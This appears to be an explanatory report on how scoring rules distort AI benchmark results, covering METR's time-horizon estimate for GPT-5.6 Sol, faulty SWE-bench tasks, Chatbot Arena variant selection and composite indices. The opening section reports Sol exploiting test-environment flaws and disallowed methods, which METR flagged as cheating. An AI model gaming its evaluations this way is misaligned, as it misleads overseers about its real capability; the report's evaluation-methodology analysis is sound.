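In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of some runs changed the result far more than any SWE-bench exclusion could. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Many of Sol's runs ended normally, but METR flagged some of them as cheating because the model had exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

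| Treatment of flagged runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where it falls to 50%, which depends largely on the long tasks. Disputed runs can therefore change a time horizon without the limit that applies to a pass rate, which can move by no more than the share of runs in dispute. When METR discarded the flagged runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so it must have flagged every usable run on them. METR could not tell from the remaining runs where Sol's success rate falls off, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time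 work. Counting the flagged runs as successes puts the 50% point far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Each interval is also calculated as if its own rule were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which rule to use. That uncertainty is larger here than the sampling error in METR's standard estimate.

Counting flagged runs as failures makes sense if the aim is to measure whether the model did the task as instructed. But it can understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Discarding the runs assumes that Sol was as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve, most of the discarded runs would have been failures, and 71 hours is too high. Counting the runs as successes gives an upper limit rather than a realistic estimate. eWeek's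 *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the evaluation doesn't establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work.

All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating. If Sol cheated in a run without METR noticing, that run counts as a success in every row of the table, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

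The highest figure is too unreliable to use here, although it would be the cautious choice for a safety decision. METR instead based its judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks. It also did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

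Part of that evidence came from the developer, OpenAI, whose legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It did publish the results of all three treatments, so readers can see how much the choice of treatment affects the score.

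### Errors, empty answers and API providers

A harness also needs rules for runs that stop early or return nothing. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI limits how many tokens, or chunks of text, a model may process on each task. If a model exceeds the limit, it has to submit its code as it stands. Epoch grades that code as usual, so the run still counts toward the score and can pass. Epoch says models reach the limit only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

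When OpenAI tested its o1 model on SWE-bench, it counted a task as incorrect if none of the model's attempts produced a valid patch (a usable set of code changes). That rule doesn't cover tasks where only some attempts produced a valid patch. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, two produce a valid patch, and one of those two passes. The model scores 50% on the task if the evaluator averages over valid patches and 20% if the evaluator averages over all attempts. Averaging over valid patches leaves out three runs but doesn't change the number of tasks, so a reader who checks only the number of tasks won't notice.

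Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both retry a question after an error on a hosting company's servers. But some hosting problems persist through every retry, and others produce a normal-looking answer that is worse than the model would otherwise have given.

Both kinds appeared when Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an open model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It sent the questions through 15 API providers, companies that run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. The Decoder reports that accuracy was around 80% through Together and Fireworks but under 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. By comparison, a model's score on the same benchmark ranged only from 74% to 80% when tested with the different prompts and settings of common testing libraries.

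Besides the rejected requests and cut-off answers already described, Epoch found settings that providers had passed on incorrectly. If a model got 80% of its returned answers right and lost answers counted as wrong, a provider would have to lose half of all answers to bring the score down to 40%. Dropping the lost answers would return the score to about 80%. But if the provider had instead passed on the wrong settings, the answers would be complete but worse, and no rule for missing runs would correct the score. The low score is accurate for that provider's own customers in both cases, but an auditor needs the number of failed requests for each provider to tell which problem caused it.

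Epoch found that providers tended to serve newer models such as GLM-4.6 worse than established ones such as Qwen3, so scores from the first days after a release need the most care. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own API implementation and standard interfaces. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* puts the largest gap between providers at 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Verdent sells a coding tool and chose those providers for their reliability, so its figure is probably near the lower end of what users would see.

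### Removing faulty tasks

Evaluators also leave out tasks because the tasks are faulty. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. For example, one task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven had other faults.

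OpenAI reviewed only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and a review of the other 362 might find more. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier, when it called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low".

OpenAI describes the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, above the 83.6% that would be the maximum if all 82 were impossible. If that score covers all 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

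Either many of those tasks were solvable, or newer models learned details in training that the descriptions leave out. OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly when the project had added it.

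Removing faulty tasks can change a ranking if some models passed those tasks from memory. Suppose two models both score 80.9% on all 500 tasks, but one passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks from memory and the other passed none. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first scores 89.4% and the second 96.8%, a gap of 7.4 points.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recomputed real leaderboards after removing tasks flagged as flawed. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken environments and faulty grading. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Removing flagged tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed rankings. On DABstep, a data-analysis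 benchmark, removing tasks with major or minor problems raised the average by about 12.8 points, while removing only those with major problems raised it by less.

A correct repair should raise the average score somewhat, because a test that rejects good solutions lowers every model's score. But removing tasks that are merely hard would also raise the average, so the increase alone doesn't show that the agent flagged the right tasks. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major problems the agent had found by reading the task materials, and confirmed 73% under a strict standard and 91% under a looser one.

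For the leaderboard comparison, the agent also read logs of earlier attempts, including the test results. This helped it find faults that appear only when a task runs, and reviewers strictly confirmed 23 of the 25 such findings that they checked on SWE-bench Verified. Reading the logs also created a risk of circular reasoning, because an auditor who knows that models failed a task may look harder for faults in it. Scores will then rise because the audit has removed failures. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test intended to rule this out. Auditors could also reduce the risk by using only the task materials and the reference solution to decide which tasks to remove, before anyone looks at how models did.

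The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had repaired some of their tasks without seeing the agent's findings. Of 21 problems they fixed, the agent had found 14 on the strict standard and 17 on the looser one. An evaluator who relied on the agent alone would therefore have left some faulty tasks in the score.

Safety benchmarks had the highest rate of major problems in the study, at 42.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for coding. About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned grading, often because another language model judged the answers unreliably or the tests covered too little. Reviewers checked tasks from 12 benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report, so their confirmation rates may not apply to safety tasks. The effect of removing flawed safety tasks on a score is also harder to predict than for coding tasks, because a poor judge can pass an unsafe answer as easily as it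 can fail a safe one.

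## Publishing the best of several tested models

When a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best result, the score can be too high even if it covers every task and includes all of the published variant's runs. An auditor who checks the denominator and whether the percentage is arithmetically possible will find nothing wrong, because the missing results belong to other variants, which outsiders may not know exist.

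### The luck of the best variant

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 70% on a certain kind of task. On a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the standard error is about 2 points, so most variants will score between 66% and 74%. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it can therefore expect to report about 74% for a model no better than the other 26.

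In practice, variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so a benchmark that happens to suit one of them suits the others too. The score of variant v can be written as

S_v = μ + σ(√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε_v)

where μ is the true pass rate, σ the standard error, Z the luck that all the variants share, ε_v the variant's own luck, and ρ the correlation between any two variants' scores. Picking the highest score exploits only the variants' own luck, because Z is the same for all of them. If e_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws, the winner's score is too high by σ√(1 − ρ) × e_k on average. With 27 variants and ρ = 0, that is 2.0 standard errors. With ρ = 0.56, √(1 − ρ) is 0.66 and the excess falls to 1.3 standard errors.

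| Variants tested | e_k | Excess if ρ = 0 | Excess if ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points | 3.0 points |

The table assumes a standard error of 2 points. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a developer can benefit from secretly testing only a few.

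The usual error bars don't account for picking the best of several models. A single model's 95% interval lies entirely above its true pass rate 2.5% of the time, but for the best of 27 independent variants, this happens about half the time.

On a safety test where a lower rate is better, the same selection makes a model look safer than it is. If 27 variants each give a harmful answer to 10% of prompts, the lowest rate observed over 500 prompts will average about 7.3% if the variants' scores are independent, and 8.2% if they are correlated at ρ = 0.56. A launch table that shows only the benchmarks on which a model did well has a similar bias, as does an index that uses the highest of several published scores for each model.

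Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true scores have standard deviation τ and each measured score also includes independent luck with standard deviation σ, the winner's expected lead over the average variant is e_k√(τ² + σ²). A fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead should reappear in a new test, which is half when τ and σ are equal.

A developer can remove the bias by choosing a variant based on its score on half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half. The standard error rises from about 2.0 to 2.9 points because the reported score uses 250 tasks instead of 500.

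### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots from users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which chatbot i has a strength π_i and beats chatbot j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the Arena's scale, a chatbot with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten votes for every one it loses, while a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes.

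*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that providers could test unnamed variants on the site without ever publishing the scores. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. It had another 16 on the Arena's separate board for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic labs tested none.

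The researchers could count Meta's 27 variants but could not see their scores, so they cannot show that Meta published the best one. Some of the variants may also have been candidates for different products. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports only that the provider with 27 variants published one model, which ranked second.

To measure the possible gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their own company, Cohere. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±20 points, implying a standard error of about 11. Two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a provider allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained several places by luck.

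They also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which Cohere had considered about equally promising. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the higher-scoring variant probably was better at winning votes. A provider who chose it would have kept some of that lead as users cast more votes.

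The study's simulated gains are harder to interpret. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing twenty. If scores are normally distributed, the first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The gain thus depends mostly on how much spread the researchers assume in the variants' scores. Their simulated variants also differ in true skill, so even the 50-point gain would not be entirely due to luck.

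### What the Arena's operators replied

In its first public response, the Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that this does not address the selection problem. The rule stops a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use, but the company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

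A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objects that the study's original simulation of selection drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, unrelated to the Arena's data. The summary's 100 points may be left over from that simulation, since the May 2025 version of the study describes a different one based on simulated votes. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raises the best score by about 11 points, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

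The best-of-k formula gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents and no ties, the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Ties would reduce this somewhat. An 11-point lead is small, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes, but the Aya experiment shows that a 17-point gap can span several ranks.

LMArena also points out that the two identical Aya copies had overlapping intervals, so their scores did not differ by more than the expected noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the best score takes advantage of that noise.

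The operators argue more convincingly that a large gain must come from a better model. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the luck in each score has a standard deviation of 6, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would lead the average by about 42 points, of which only 3 or 4 would be luck. That score would be nearly right for the model, but if a competitor had submitted only one model, comparing the two scores would be a poor way to judge which company builds better models on average.

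How quickly the luck fades depends on which votes are counted. The Arena used to announce a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from before its release. If the model then gets 2,000 new votes, averaging all 4,000 halves the luck, while using only the new ones removes it. LMArena said it planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. A provider that tests ten avoids the label and still gains about three-quarters as much from luck as one that tests 27.

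Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and permanent publication of every score. The expected boost from luck would be about two-fifths as large with three variants as with 27, provided the company didn't test one batch after another. Publishing every score would let readers estimate the boost themselves.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that Cohere has had two to three times as many pre-release tests as xAI or OpenAI since January 2025. Some of Cohere's tests were for the study. LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly state that everyone may test multiple variants, which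 suggests that the existing policy was less clear.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere and began the study after noticing that users rarely saw one of its models, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did not dispute the 27 variants in its reply.

### Unequal votes and retired models

Some models appeared in far more contests than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Extra votes don't raise a score by themselves, and they make it less subject to chance. The concern is that companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the users' prompts, which they could use for training. Companies also get more prompts with each additional private variant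 they test.

Prompts repeat often enough to make this useful. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three data mixtures and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. Its win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the mixture, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Another language model judged the ArenaHard answers, and LMArena objects that the results are not evidence of how people vote on the live site. The experiment does show that a developer can gain a lot on one kind of prompt without improving in general.

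The Arena also stopped testing many models without notice. It officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests. This affected about 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of models whose weights are public. The retired models' old results still help determine all models' scores, even though users now ask different questions.

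In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through completely changed the final ranking. The simulation used deliberately strong contrasts, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first type of task and 20% on the second. The shift on the real site would probably be smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the votes alone, because the retired models never faced the newer prompts. LMArena said it planned to mark retired models clearly.

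### The charges against Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* reports that Maverick quickly took second place on the Arena. The version ranked there was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Critics soon accused Meta of several kinds of manipulation. Press reports often conflate these accusations, although the alleged practices would affect a score in different ways and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

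One charge is that Meta tested many variants and published the best. The count of 27 supports the claim that it tested many, which the Arena's policy allowed. The private scores that could show whether it published the best have not been released. If the charge is true, some of Maverick's lead was luck and would have faded with new votes.

Another concern is that Meta used different variants for different benchmarks. The Arena's operators confirmed that the experimental version was not the standard model. They said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The experimental version's answers were longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. The operators then updated their rules and tested the standard Maverick, which ranked behind older models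 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

Anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the experimental version ranked on the Arena, so the Arena rank did not belong in the same column as the standard version's other scores. This charge has little to do with luck. The experimental version may really have been the second-best model at winning votes, in which case thousands of new votes would have confirmed its rank. An auditor can detect the mismatch by comparing the exact model names behind each score and running the public version again.

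Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later supported this part of the criticism. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a January 2026 Financial Times interview, Heikkilä quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and paraphrases him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* described this as using different models "to game the numbers", which is a stronger claim about motive than Heikkilä's paraphrase.

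LeCun was a senior insider, but a separate unit developed Llama, and he had disagreed with the company about its direction. He also told Heikkilä that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". His account supports the charge about different models, but he gave no number of variants and did not mention training on test data.

The most serious accusation is that Meta trained Llama 4 on the test questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* describes the claims as online rumors and reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called this one "simply not true". His denial does not contradict LeCun, because a company can use different models for different benchmarks without training any of them on the answers.

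Independent tests do not settle the question either. The LessWrong post *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* notes that Artificial Analysis confirmed Meta's scores, but only on the benchmarks Meta had chosen. A model that had memorized the answers would get the same scores when someone else ran the test. New questions of the same type and difficulty would give better evidence.

Even the early independent scores depended on the grading rules. Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, as The Decoder reported. An outsider comparing Scout's first independent score with Meta's figures could have mistaken the effect of answer formatting for exaggeration by Meta.

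### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested, so they can't subtract the gain expected from luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead takes a model's published lead over one competitor and calculates how many hidden variants the developer could have tested before luck alone became a plausible explanation. The method resembles the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's "file-drawer number" from 1979, which is the number of unpublished studies showing no effect that would be enough to overturn a published finding.

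The null hypothesis is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the competitor. The auditor doesn't know how good the hidden variants are, so for the test they assume that every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, the case in which luck is most likely to produce a lead. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, at least one variant is probably better, though not necessarily the one the developer published.

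The test first divides the lead by its standard error to get a value z. For a single model and a one-sided 5% test, z must be at least 1.64. The auditor then needs the correlation ρ_w between the scores of two variants and the correlation ρ_b between a variant and the competitor. If all scores have the same standard error σ, the standard error of the lead is σ√(2(1 − ρ_b)), because luck that both models share cancels out. The leads of two variants over the same competitor have the correlation

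r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b)/(2 − 2ρ_b)

Even if all the models' scores are independent, r is 0.5, because a competitor who was unlucky on the test makes every variant look better. The probability that the best of k equally good variants leads by more than z is

p_k(z) = E[1 − Φ((z − √r × G)/√(1 − r))^k]

Here G is the luck common to all the leads, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and E is the average over G. For a given G, the k-th power is the probability that every variant stays below z. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one exceeds z.

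For each value of ρ_w, the auditor finds the largest k for which p_k(z) is at most 5%. Plotting k against ρ_w gives the *sensitivity curve*. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, p_k(z) stays at or below 5% with up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve rises with the correlation because nearly identical variants offer few separate chances of a lucky score. If the variants' scores are identical, testing more of them doesn't change p_k(z).

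The correlation has to be a minimum that holds for every pair of models, rather than an average. For example, a family of 20 near-copies and one very different model would have a high average correlation, but the different model would still give the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

Yang and Chen express the effect of correlation as an equivalent number of independent variants. With ρ_b = 0.5, 27 correlated variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the correlated variants are. That threshold is a z of roughly 2.3 to 2.8. The standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and needs no assumption about correlation, requires 2.9.

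### Most leads were too small before any correction

Yang and Chen applied the test to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than an adjacently ranked model from another provider. Of these, 391 failed the ordinary test, which does not correct for hidden variants. The median z was 0.17, so the typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error.

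The benchmarks could not distinguish the two models in these 391 rankings, though the rankings may still be correct. Neighbors on a crowded leaderboard are also the hardest pairs to separate, and a lead over a model 50 places lower would have better support. For most of these claims, though, hidden selection is a secondary problem, because ordinary sampling error is already enough to explain the lead.

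The correction matters for the few claims that pass without it. The third-ranked model's lead (z = 1.81) loses support if the provider tested as few as three variants. The second-ranked model's lead (z = 3.26) still passes with the Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. The new method's formula does not apply to that lead because the two models are too similar, with a correlation of 0.56.

The top-ranked model had a z of 2.61. Its lead withstands 13 hidden variants at a correlation of 0.42 and 17 at 0.56, the two values that Yang and Chen use for their verdicts. To withstand 27, every pair would need a correlation of at least 0.69. That calculation treats the standard error and the correlation with the competitor as known, although the auditor has to estimate both from a model that may have been selected. Allowing for this raises the required correlation to 0.85 and lowers the number of variants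 the lead withstands at 0.56 to eight.

On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model had a z of 3.01 and passed all the main corrections for 27 variants, while the first-ranked model had a z of 2.44 and did not pass them all. A higher rank therefore does not mean a better-supported lead, because the support depends on the gap to the competitor.

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and nobody has documented a similar number for any provider on these leaderboards. Yang and Chen use 27 as a reference point. They also write that Meta released the best of its 27 variants, which the Arena evidence does not establish.

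### Why 0.90 and 0.46 describe the same models

A sensitivity curve is useful only if its horizontal axis uses the right correlation. Yang and Chen trained five variants of the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they used the plain average of the two benchmark results, which is the score a leaderboard would show.

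The difference comes from the weights. The pooled calculation counts each question equally, so MMLU gets 91% of the weight. The leaderboard gives each benchmark half the weight, but GSM8K has only about a tenth as many questions as MMLU. Because the variance of an average over n questions is proportional to 1/n, GSM8K contributes about 91% of the sampling variance in the final score.

The variants correlated at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these correlations by the number of questions gives 0.91 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.40, or about 0.89. Weighting them by their share of the variance gives 0.09 × 0.94 + 0.91 × 0.40, or about 0.45. Both results are close to the published figures, although the exact pooled calculation also includes the difference in average difficulty between the benchmarks.

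An auditor who used a correlation of 0.90 would badly underestimate the effect of selection. By the formula σ√(1 − ρ) × e_k, the best of 27 variants gains 0.6 standard errors at that correlation, but about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.46.

The lower figure isn't always right either, because it is based on the assumption that a new version of the test would contain different questions from the same subjects. When Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the units that might change, the correlation of the leaderboard score rose to 0.92. The same subjects are difficult for all the variants, so swapping whole subjects moves their scores up or down together. Swapping subjects also makes the MMLU result more variable, which gives it more influence on the correlation. Under this assumption, the third-ranked model on the first leaderboard no longer passes even the uncorrected test.

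The correlation also varied with the training method. Ten variants trained by preference optimization, which adjusts a model toward answers that people prefer, had a typical correlation of 0.81 on the leaderboard score. For the groups trained on example answers, the typical correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a correlation measured on a few public models also holds for a company's private variants.

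The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. Many developers instead test a variant, study its mistakes and use what they learn to train the next one. Each round can fit the model more closely to the benchmark, and neither the count nor the correlation reflects this.

This test cannot show that hidden testing took place. A lead may fail the test even if the developer tested only one model, because the margin was narrow, and may pass even if the developer tested dozens, because one was much better. Yang and Chen state that they make no claim about any provider's private conduct. An auditor needs the developer's records or the testing platform's logs to establish how many variants there were.

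## Missing scores in composite indices and leaderboards

A composite index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. Few models have a score on every benchmark, because developers publish different sets of results, old models go offline and some tests are expensive to run. Whoever builds the index has to decide how to handle missing scores, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two models even when every published score is correct.

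The simplest rule is to average whatever scores exist. The *AI model leaderboard* on the directory website There's AI For That does this for eight benchmarks. None of its top five models has more than four scores, and two of the benchmarks have no scores for any of the five. The other six benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), science (GPQA Diamond), mathematics (AIME 2025), programming (SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench) and questions with images (MMMU).

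| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Thinking | – | 92.4 | 100.0 | 80.0 | – | – | 90.8 |
| Grok 3 Think | – | 84.6 | 93.3 | – | 79.4 | – | 85.8 |
| GPT 5.1 | – | 88.1 | 94.6 | 74.9 | – | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 85.2 | 84.3 | – | – | 80.0 | – | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 87.0 | – | 80.9 | – | 80.7 | 82.9 |

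Grok 3 Think ranks above GPT 5.1, although GPT 5.1 scored higher on both benchmarks they share. GPT 5.1's average includes its 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, where Grok has no score. Without that result, GPT 5.1 would average 89.0 and rank second, so a developer can gain a rank by not reporting a low score. Gemma 4 likewise ranks above Claude Opus 4.5 despite scoring lower on GPQA Diamond, the only benchmark they share.

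The site prints the number of available scores beside each average, so a careful reader can see the gaps. The ranking itself ignores them.

### Shared benchmarks, penalties and predictions

One remedy is to compare models only on benchmarks with scores for all of them. For these five models that leaves only GPQA Diamond, on which GPT 5.1 ranks second and Grok drops to fourth. But the new ranking uses only five of the 16 scores in the table, and adding a model without a GPQA result would leave no shared benchmark. Comparing two models at a time keeps more of the data, but can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on different tests.

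Another option is to penalise missing scores. If the site counted each one as zero, GPT 5.1 would come first with 42.7 and GPT 5.2 second with 34.1, even though GPT 5.2 scored higher on all three benchmarks they share. The penalty discourages hiding results, but here the ranking would mostly reflect how many results the site has collected. Requiring a minimum number of scores is a gentler penalty, but a minimum of four would remove every model in the table except GPT 5.1.

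A third approach is to predict the missing scores. GPT 5.1 leads Grok by 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.3 on AIME, an average of 2.4. If that average lead held on the other three benchmarks, Grok would score 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 81.8% on MMMU, and GPT 5.1 would score 81.8% on LiveCodeBench. Across all five benchmarks, GPT 5.1 would then average 84.7% and Grok 82.3%.

All the evidence about which model is better still comes from two benchmarks, even though the comparison appears to cover five. Treating the predicted cells as measurements would make the error bars too small, as does filling in missing runs with the mean. Adding a fixed lead can also predict impossible scores, such as 103% on AIME for a model three points better than GPT 5.2.

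### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids both problems by treating capability as a hidden quantity that a model's scores reveal imperfectly, much as an exam reveals a student's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method in a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. They expect model m to get the following score on benchmark b:

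score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model one unit above it scores 88%, so equal increases in capability add less to the score as it approaches 100%.

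To estimate these quantities, the researchers look for the values that minimise

Σ (published score − σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)))²

plus a small penalty on large values. The sum covers only pairs of a model and a benchmark for which a score exists. The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table would have had 6,802 cells, so about 81% were empty. An empty cell adds no term to the sum, which means that it counts neither as a zero nor as an average.

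The fit would be equally good if every capability and difficulty increased by the same constant, or if the whole scale were stretched. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index converts these values to a scale that is easier to read.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the rest. Few if any models have informative scores on both WinoGrande, which is now very easy, and FrontierMath, which was very hard when it came out. But some models were tested on WinoGrande and a harder benchmark, and others on that harder benchmark and FrontierMath. If two groups of benchmarks had no models in common, the data would not be enough to place them on one scale.

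This approach works well for one common kind of gap. Evaluators don't run weak models on FrontierMath because the models would score close to zero. Results on easier tests already show that these models are weak, so the missing scores would add little information.

The difficulty of a new benchmark is harder to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero. The scores then lie on the flat part of the curve, where a hard benchmark and an extremely hard one look much the same. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

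### Rescaling and the highest score

The index has grown since the 2025 study. Epoch AI now fits it to 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores and models released before 2023, for which data are sparse.

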